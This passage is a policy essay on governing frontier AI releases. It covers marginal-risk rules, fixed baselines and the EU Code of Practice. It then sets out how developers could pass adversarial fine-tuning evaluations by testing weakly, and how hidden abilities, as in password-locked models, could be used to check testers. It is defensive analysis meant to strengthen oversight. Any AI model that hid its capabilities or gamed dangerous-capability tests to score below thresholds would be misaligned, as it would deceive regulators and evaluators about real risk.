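The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a high-level consensus that people should judge the risks of openness by how much risk a release adds beyond existing alternatives. If a model offers nothing that freely downloadable models don't, keeping its weights secret hurts researchers and small companies and has little benefit. Wallace and colleagues emphasized this comparison more for gpt-oss than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because the company would have no real way to intervene after publishing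 the weights.

The same reasoning appears in the EU's Code. Signatories don't have to meet its security requirements for a model less capable than one the public can already download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

But a marginal rule can permit any level of danger if it is applied repeatedly. Suppose that the best public model scores 40 and that each new release may exceed the best existing one by up to 4 points. The fifth release can reach 60. Each approval follows the rule, so the body never has a reason to refuse the release that crosses the danger threshold. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI warned about this pattern. Tse and colleagues want developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend calls for a different threshold.

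Marginal rules also give the least careful developer a lot of influence. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI, under its revised framework, would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. If every company had that policy, one company's bad release would weaken the limits on all the others.

Anthropic changed its approach in 2026 for a related reason. Its earlier policy committed it to keeping the absolute risk from its own models acceptable, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic now argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. It therefore separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the company's new Risk Reports will assess both overall and marginal risk, so Anthropic could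 still report that the industry had become too dangerous.

If an enforced halt holds every developer to the same approval requirement, it is harder for any of them to justify a dangerous model by saying that a rival is about to build one. Open weights released before the halt would still be available, and some countries might not take part, but the approving body would control most new increases in capability.

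Fixing the baseline keeps the comparison but prevents the upward drift. In biology, OpenAI defines High capability by how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. For weapons that would otherwise need world-leading specialists, Anthropic's baseline is a hypothetical world with only the best AI models of 2023. If the baseline score is b and the permitted increase is m, the limit is always b + m, so the rule is an absolute threshold. However, the comparison becomes less realistic each year, because a model could greatly outperform the tools of 2021 and still add nothing to what people can download today.

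The EU's Code also limits the drift. A developer can skip some requirements, including outside evaluation, for a model that scores no higher than a "safe reference model" on quick benchmarks and has no other known feature that makes it riskier. The reference model must have gone through a full assessment or have been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025. This makes it harder for a developer to exempt a long series of models by comparing each one with the one before it.

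The consensus on marginal risk concerns the release of weights, and the same standard makes less sense for permission to train a more capable model. In the example, an open model already scores 58, so a developer can fairly argue that publishing a model that scores 57 would change little. But 58 is also only 2 points below the danger threshold, which is a reason for caution about training a more capable model. An approving body could apply an absolute threshold at every approval stage and consider marginal risk only when a developer wants to publish the weights of a model already below that threshold.

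### How to pass by testing weakly

If a rule required a developer only to fine-tune its model adversarially and show that the fine-tuned model scored below 60, the developer could comply honestly and still get a dangerous model approved.

Suppose one training run in four produces a version that scores 62, which fails, while the others score 57, which passes. A developer that does a single run has a 75% chance of passing. If it does ten runs, its chance is about 6% if it reports the highest score, but it will almost certainly pass if it reports the average. In all three cases, the developer could truthfully claim to have fine-tuned the model and measured the result.

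A developer could get a lower score in many other ways. It could assume an attacker with little money, use training data that any student could collect, leave out web browsing, or stop training as soon as progress slowed. It could test an early version and do the most effective post-training afterwards. It could also fail to notice a fault, like the wrong settings behind GLM-5.3's first ExploitBench score in Japan. A developer hoping for approval has little reason to investigate a low score.

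*Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) defines success more strictly, requiring the worst score across every attack within the budget and every test format to stay at or below the threshold. The measurement must also use the numerical precision at which people will run the model. Many users download compressed copies with rounded weights, and the paper reports that rounding can distort evaluations both before and after an attack. Otherwise, a developer could choose a convenient format and precision and get a pass that doesn't apply to the version most people use.

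This definition removes the loopholes in theory, but no tester can try every attack, so a workable requirement has to specify how much testing is enough.

### What a workable requirement would fix in advance

The attacker budget should cover computing power, data, expertise and time. Anthropic already describes a well-resourced team with millions of dollars and help from people with recent PhDs from leading programmes, much like the attacker in the gpt-oss test. Tse and colleagues distinguish four groups: ordinary users who don't change the weights, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and organisations with resources comparable to the original developer's. A requirement could set a budget for each group that can modify the model and publish the score at each budget. It could then tolerate less danger at the lowest budget, because far more people have those resources.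 For AI self-improvement, the budget would have to match what the developer could spend.

The list of dangerous domains also affects what the test can detect. The EU's Code goes beyond the three areas that OpenAI tracks and includes nuclear and radiological threats, large-scale manipulation, and loss of control. Fine-tuning tests work less well for loss of control than for most other dangers, because loss of control depends partly on how a model tends to behave. If testers train a model to deceive people, its later deception is evidence that it can deceive, but not that the original model would have. They need to test the unmodified model separately to find out whether it would.

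The requirement also needs a rule for combining several benchmarks within each domain. In the gpt-oss test, the fully trained model scored above the human expert baseline on Gryphon and below it on the other three biology benchmarks. It would have failed a rule that rejected any model that beat experts on one benchmark, but passed a rule that rejected only models that beat them on all four. Averaged across the four benchmarks, gpt-oss would have scored slightly higher than the experts, at 50.3 to 47.6.

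Commentators choose which of these results to cite. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) uses gpt-oss to show how close open models have come to the frontier, and cites Tacit Knowledge, a benchmark on which the best models scored within five points of experts. On ProtocolQA, gpt-oss scored 26 points below them. Both results are accurate, so a body that chose its benchmarks after seeing the scores could justify either approving or refusing a model.

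Minimum effort is harder to define than a budget, since testers can waste money. A rule could require a set number of training runs, use the result of the best one, and make testers check failures for software faults and refusals. Under the EU's Code, evaluators should get enough computing power for repeat runs, access to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and usually at least 20 business days. Signatories must also bring in qualified outside evaluators unless the model is similar to a safe reference model or they can't find any evaluators. If they can't find any, they only have to account for the extra uncertainty when judging the risk. An approving body would do better to postpone the decision in that case, because otherwise a developer could benefit from a shortage of evaluators.

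Evaluators could also check the testers' skill. Before testing the real model, a team would receive a practice model with a hidden ability of known strength, like the password-locked models that Greenblatt and colleagues built. If the team couldn't recover, say, 90% of that ability, its failure to find danger in the real model would be weak evidence that the model is safe. This exercise would test only whether the team can reveal hidden skills, so a second would have to measure how well it can teach a new one. A rival team could then have a few weeks to try to beat the official score on the real model, with a reward if it succeeded.

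The threshold should be public before testing starts. The EU's Code requires signatories to set measurable risk levels for each danger it names, including at least one level that the model has not reached. They must send their full framework to the EU's AI Office, but they have to publish a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce risk. Even this limited disclosure is better than a secret internal threshold, because a regulator can check whether the developer has moved it. Publishing the threshold might help a developer train its model to score just below the limit, so evaluators should keep the test questions secret even when the passing score is public.

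The rule should also cover cases where the evidence is unclear. OpenAI said in its announcement about Astra that it acted without proof of Critical capability because it could not rule it out. Under that cautious standard, the model in the worked example, which scored 57, would fail unless the test was large enough to show that its true score was below 60.

An allowance for later gains has to cover both weak testing and future improvement. The EU's Code requires a safety margin for each, and suggests looking at how accurate similar assessments have been. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, from ailabwatch, quotes OpenAI accepting that a single attempt to bring out a model's abilities gives only a lower bound. The size of the allowance is hard to choose. If the threshold were 60 and the allowance were 30 points, enough to cover the rise from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, a model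 would have to score below 30 to pass.

The right allowance depends on when the approving body can next intervene. If the developer of a closed model must stop for a new test before the next large round of post-training, a small allowance may be enough. For an open model, the allowance has to cover everything that others might add until attackers have a better model to use. The same fine-tuned score could therefore justify approving a model for closed use but not for open release.

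Certain events should trigger a retest. Under the EU's Code, developers must update their assessment after further post-training, new tools, a serious incident or a marked improvement in testing methods, if the change materially undermines their case that the risks are acceptable. Developers who change the model itself must finish the new assessment before releasing that change. The most capable models also need an updated assessment at least every six months, with some exceptions. Tse and colleagues would add changes in the training data, the model's design or the form of release to the list of triggers. A fine-tuning requirement also needs to trigger a retest when someone outside the test publishes a modified version that beats the official worst-case score.

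The rule should state in advance what happens if a model fails a retest. The approving body could withdraw permission for the next training run and restrict a closed model until its developer had improved the safeguards. For an open model, it could only warn defenders, ask hosting sites to remove the most dangerous versions, and increase the allowance for later models.
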